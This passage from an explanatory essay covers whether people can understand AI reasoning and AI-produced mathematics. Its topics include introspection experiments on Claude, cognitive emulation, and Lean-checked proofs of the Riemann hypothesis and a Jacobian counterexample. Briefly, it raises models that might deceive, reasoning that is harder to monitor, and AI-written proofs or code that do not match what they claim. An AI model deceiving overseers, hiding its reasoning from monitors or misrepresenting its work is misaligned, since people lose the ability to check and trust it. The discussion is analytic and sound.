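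Asking further questions does not solve this. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that conversation alone cannot distinguish real introspection from plausible invention. He inserted the pattern for a known concept into a model's internal numbers and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Sometimes it did, and named the concept correctly. In the experiments on Claude's reportable patterns, a model with the "lightning" pattern inserted also reported a thought about lightning.

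Some self-reports are therefore connected to what is going on inside the model, but another of those experiments shows that the connection is limited. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" among the reportable patterns. Claude then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, answered Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, because the part of the network that did the writing was not using the part that did the reporting.

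Human experts, like the doctors who could not justify their own rules to Clancey, are in much the same position. An explanation that misdescribes the model's computation may still teach someone to add or play chess if it gives the right answers, but it doesn't help a supervisor judge whether a particular decision was sound. Kim and colleagues accept that conversation is a poor tool for high-stakes work with a model that might deceive. They suggest questioning such a model while altering its internals, so that its account has to agree with what the researchers can see.

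### Cognitive emulation

Reading neurons, coining words and questioning the model are all ways to translate its concepts without changing them. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, a London AI company, wanted to change the reasoning itself. In *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a short proposal published online, they argued for building systems that think in human-like steps and would be good at chess for the same reasons that people are. These systems would reproduce the logic of human thought rather than the brain's neurons. They would have as few opaque components as possible, with a record of where each one was and why it was needed.

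Michie and Johnston had asked for much the same thing in 1984, but they wanted people to be able to question a machine's decisions, while Leahy and Alfour mainly wanted to predict the limits of what a machine could do. People have long experience of how human reasoning succeeds and fails, so a system that reasoned in the same way should surprise them less. Leahy and Alfour's proposal is the most demanding form of the matching claim, because it covers the order and structure of reasoning as well as the vocabulary. It differs from the rules claim because it does not require people to write the knowledge as rules.

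Leahy and Alfour called their own proposal naive, and it set out aims without explaining how to build such a system. Earlier attempts to copy experts suggest that this is hard because experts cannot put much of their skill into words. Using a language model for the steps nobody can write down makes part of the system opaque again. The model's output may read like human reasoning, as the explanation of 36 + 59 did, while a different process produces the answer. The system would probably also perform worse, which Michie and Johnston were willing to accept but a company whose competitors train ever larger networks may not be.

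By the end of 2024 Conjecture was calling its plan "cognitive software", in which developers specify a task as a series of small steps and confine the AI to bounded parts of it. Leahy and Alfour also helped write *The Compendium* (2024), which argues against the race to build superintelligent machines. The leading companies did not adopt cognitive emulation, and the strongest models of late 2026 still acquire their abilities through training.

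Those models do often write out their reasoning before they answer, in ordinary language and in steps a person can follow. No widely used system comes closer to what Leahy and Alfour asked for. This may not last, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

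## Computer-checked proofs: explicit steps that people cannot follow

In mathematics, language models can write out their reasoning so fully that another program can check every step. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a *formal proof* as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic. No representation in the earlier cases was this explicit. If explicit rules brought understanding, people would understand formal proofs better than anything else a machine produces.

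### A proof in two lines

Lean is a language for writing formal proofs and a program for checking them. The first step of the zoo example looks like this:

```
theorem swifty (hair mammal : Prop) (rule : hair → mammal) (fact : hair) : mammal :=
  rule fact
```

The first line states that Swifty is a mammal, given a rule that having hair implies being a mammal and the fact that Swifty has hair. The second line proves this by applying the rule to the fact. Lean checks that the rule requires evidence of hair, that the fact is evidence of hair, and that the result is the stated conclusion. Lean would reject "rule rule" as the second line, because a rule about hair is not evidence of hair.

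Longer proofs consist of many such steps. A small program called the *kernel* checks them all, so nobody has to trust the person or machine that wrote the proof. Proofs can also cite earlier theorems instead of proving them again. According to Hales, Mathlib, Lean's main library, has nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines.

But the kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

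### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line in the complex plane. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

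On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper in English. That is nearly seven times the length of Mathlib. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that it is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

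1. The statement is the one already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. Two separate tools found that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several independent checkers accepted the proof.

The last point matters because Lean had a logical bug earlier that year. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

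Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks on all 175,187 files. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) also records that on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and six checkers accepted it. The proofs could be posted and checked without anyone knowing why the hypothesis is true.

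### What people understood

Alpöge, his colleague Tristan Buckmaster and others announced two more results on the same day, both about the equations of fluid flow. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranked all three results by how "digested" they were. A proof that people could read came first, one with a clear strategy but a paper that needed more work came second, and the Riemann proof came last.

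The claimed proof's vocabulary does not seem to be the main obstacle. After a very early look, Tao thought the proof used the full power of modern work in the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry, both established fields. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio saw in it most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

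Size is an obvious obstacle. At an optimistic ten seconds a line, reading 17 million lines would take more than five years without a break. A version in ordinary mathematical writing would also be long. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first gave the length of such a version as over 250,000 pages, then said this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000.

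At the same speed, the 76,000-line edition would take about nine days. A patient expert could perhaps get through it, but she might accept every line and still have no idea how the argument worked. Sernau's group also posted an edition meant to be readable, which has 300,000 lines, about four times as many. Shapiro's readable chess trees were likewise larger in total than the tangled ones.

A formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from September 2026 shows that people can follow a proof even when its code is too long to read. Anthropic's models produced the proof in 11 days, and nobody is going to read its 13 million lines. But Buzzard explains in *FLT* (2026), also on Xena, that it follows an account of the argument that three mathematicians published in 1995. Number theorists can study that account and leave the code to the checker, whereas for the Riemann hypothesis they had only the code.

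### Turning code back into mathematics

Rubinstein has started to write the missing account, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. By 22 November his working guide ran to 265 pages, in the style of classical number theory. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates, which it proves from published theorems, and one main inequality, which sets an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes. The guide doesn't prove this inequality, but reduces it to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical terms and works through the simplest case in detail. None of the hypotheses has a full proof in the guide yet.

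This is good evidence that AI can help find the outline of a formal proof quickly. The thirteen hypotheses also divide the remaining work into separate problems, much as Shapiro's hierarchy did for a chess ending. But the guide is unfinished, and nobody has tested how well people can use its ideas on a new problem.

AI systems can also rewrite ordinary papers. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, quotes a complaint that most of the papers OpenAI released in October 2026 were hard even for experts to read. Someone asked Claude to rewrite one of them and got a better-written version.

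A readable version may not match the checked proof, however, which is the old worry about a friendly front end. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. OpenAI had published a written proof alongside a Lean proof, and the paper showed that the two do not correspond. The Lean check therefore established the theorem but not the written argument. Someone who learns from such a written proof may be learning a different proof from the one Lean checked, possibly one with gaps. Experts would also have to check Rubinstein's guide as mathematics, or match it to the code step by step.

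### A counterexample that anyone can check

An AI result from July 2026 has the opposite proportions. The *Jacobian conjecture* concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length by adding and multiplying. The conjecture was that if different inputs always give different outputs near every point, then no two inputs anywhere share an output. To test the first condition, mathematicians check that a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is a constant other than 0.

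Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map. With u = 1 + xy, it turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

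The determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map passes the local test. But the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, u is −1/2 and the first formula gives −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The remaining calculations need only school algebra.

People can check the example without understanding why it works. Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that in this form it looks like "a massive miracle". For polynomials of this degree, the determinant could have more than 1,300 coefficients besides the constant, and here all of them are zero. In van Emden and Vellino's terms, the formula is human-executable but not human-intelligible, like Thompson's endgame table.

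Tao wrote his "digestion" to remove as many of the miracles as he could. He started from the multiplication of a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. Different pairs can give the same cubic:

t³ − 6t² + 11t − 6 = (t − 1)(t² − 5t + 6) = (t − 2)(t² − 4t + 3) = (t − 3)(t² − 3t + 2)

Three inputs therefore share an output, as the three points above do. But close to any one of them there is no ambiguity. If the cubic changes slightly, its roots move slightly away from 1, 2 and 3. Someone who knows that the linear factor was t − 1 can take the root that is still near 1. (This requires that the linear factor has no root in common with the quadratic, which Tao guarantees with an extra equation.)

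The two factors have five coefficients between them, and two equations reduce these to three free numbers. The hard part is choosing equations so that the remaining pairs match the points of ordinary three-dimensional space exactly. Tao found that one kind of choice works and checked it by calculation, but says he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. He also says he discussed the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations.

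His account is many times longer than the formula but easier to understand, because it uses the idea, already known to mathematicians, that a cubic with three roots splits in three ways. The published formula contained no trace of this idea, yet people recovered it within days. People can therefore come to understand a machine's result even when the machine did not present it in human concepts. It helped that this result was small enough for one person to analyze.

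### A proxy for understanding

On 11 September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration that Tao also signed and posted. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding and insight. In the past, solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until they reached the textbooks. The medallists fear that by treating famous problems as benchmarks, AI companies will produce answers without this process.

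De Toffoli and Duede (2026) explain in *After Math* why the proxy used to work. They separate a *logical* proof, which a machine can check, from an *intelligible* one, which gives people ideas they can grasp, share and use. Nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas behind it, so the two usually came together. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one, and De Toffoli and Duede argue that this gives an answer rather than a solution.

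They are just as concerned that a proof written in human concepts can be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a colleague posted, a year earlier than planned, Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which was written without AI. Torres reports that about eight hours later, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies to the medallists in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), on the site Proofs and Prompts. He points out that mathematicians already routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. Some human proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups, run to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. He concludes that building on verified machine proofs gives mathematicians more tools.

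Nguyen is right that people can use a theorem without understanding it. But a mathematician who cites such a theorem can usually find someone who understands it, or at least someone who understands each part. In late November 2026, nobody could yet explain the whole Riemann proof, so number theorists were in much the same position as Berliner and Day at Toronto.

How much this matters depends on the problem. Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem would barely change practical work such as weather forecasting, which already has good methods. Most of the problem's value lay in the ideas that people might develop while solving it, so he worried that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil it as a source of further advances. An answer to the Riemann hypothesis would be more useful by itself, because mathematicians have already worked out many of its consequences.

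In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) thinks the declaration goes too far in treating understanding as the single right aim, since some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means. His research group in Cambridge had tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it, and he concedes that language models now succeed without the insights from that approach. This counts against the idea that a machine must reason like a mathematician to do mathematics well. Michie's claim was about whether people could use the machine, so Gowers's experience doesn't refute it.

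### Relying on a proof without following it

Suppose someone has proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error in an estimate of the number of primes stays below a given limit. This theorem can replace the zoo's rule about hair, and Alpöge's theorem can replace the fact. The same two words, "rule fact", then prove that the limit holds. The new proof is as certain as the two theorems it combines, and its author need not have read any of the 17 million lines.

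Formal proofs can lie far outside Michie's human window and still be both trustworthy and useful. Using a result without understanding it is riskier in medicine. The pneumonia network's predictions were accurate, but they depended on how hospitals had treated past patients, and someone had to understand the asthma pattern to see the danger of acting on them. A theorem has no such hidden dependence, because every assumption is in its statement or the rules of logic. Thompson's table was also always right, but a player who could not explain its moves had to consult it at every turn, whereas a mathematician can cite a theorem once and build on it without going back to the proof.

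The same separation is possible in software, where engineers prove that a program meets its specification. Langley (2026) writes in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is correct, all that matters in theory is that a proof exists. In practice, engineers have also had to organise their proofs so they could repair them when the code changed, though Langley expects automation to reduce this need.

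People still have to understand the statement being proved. For the Riemann hypothesis this was easy, because experts had examined Mathlib's version long before anyone proved it. Other cases are harder. Of about 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, Buzzard counts around 38 in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI had not said that it did). In the same month, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. He writes that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.
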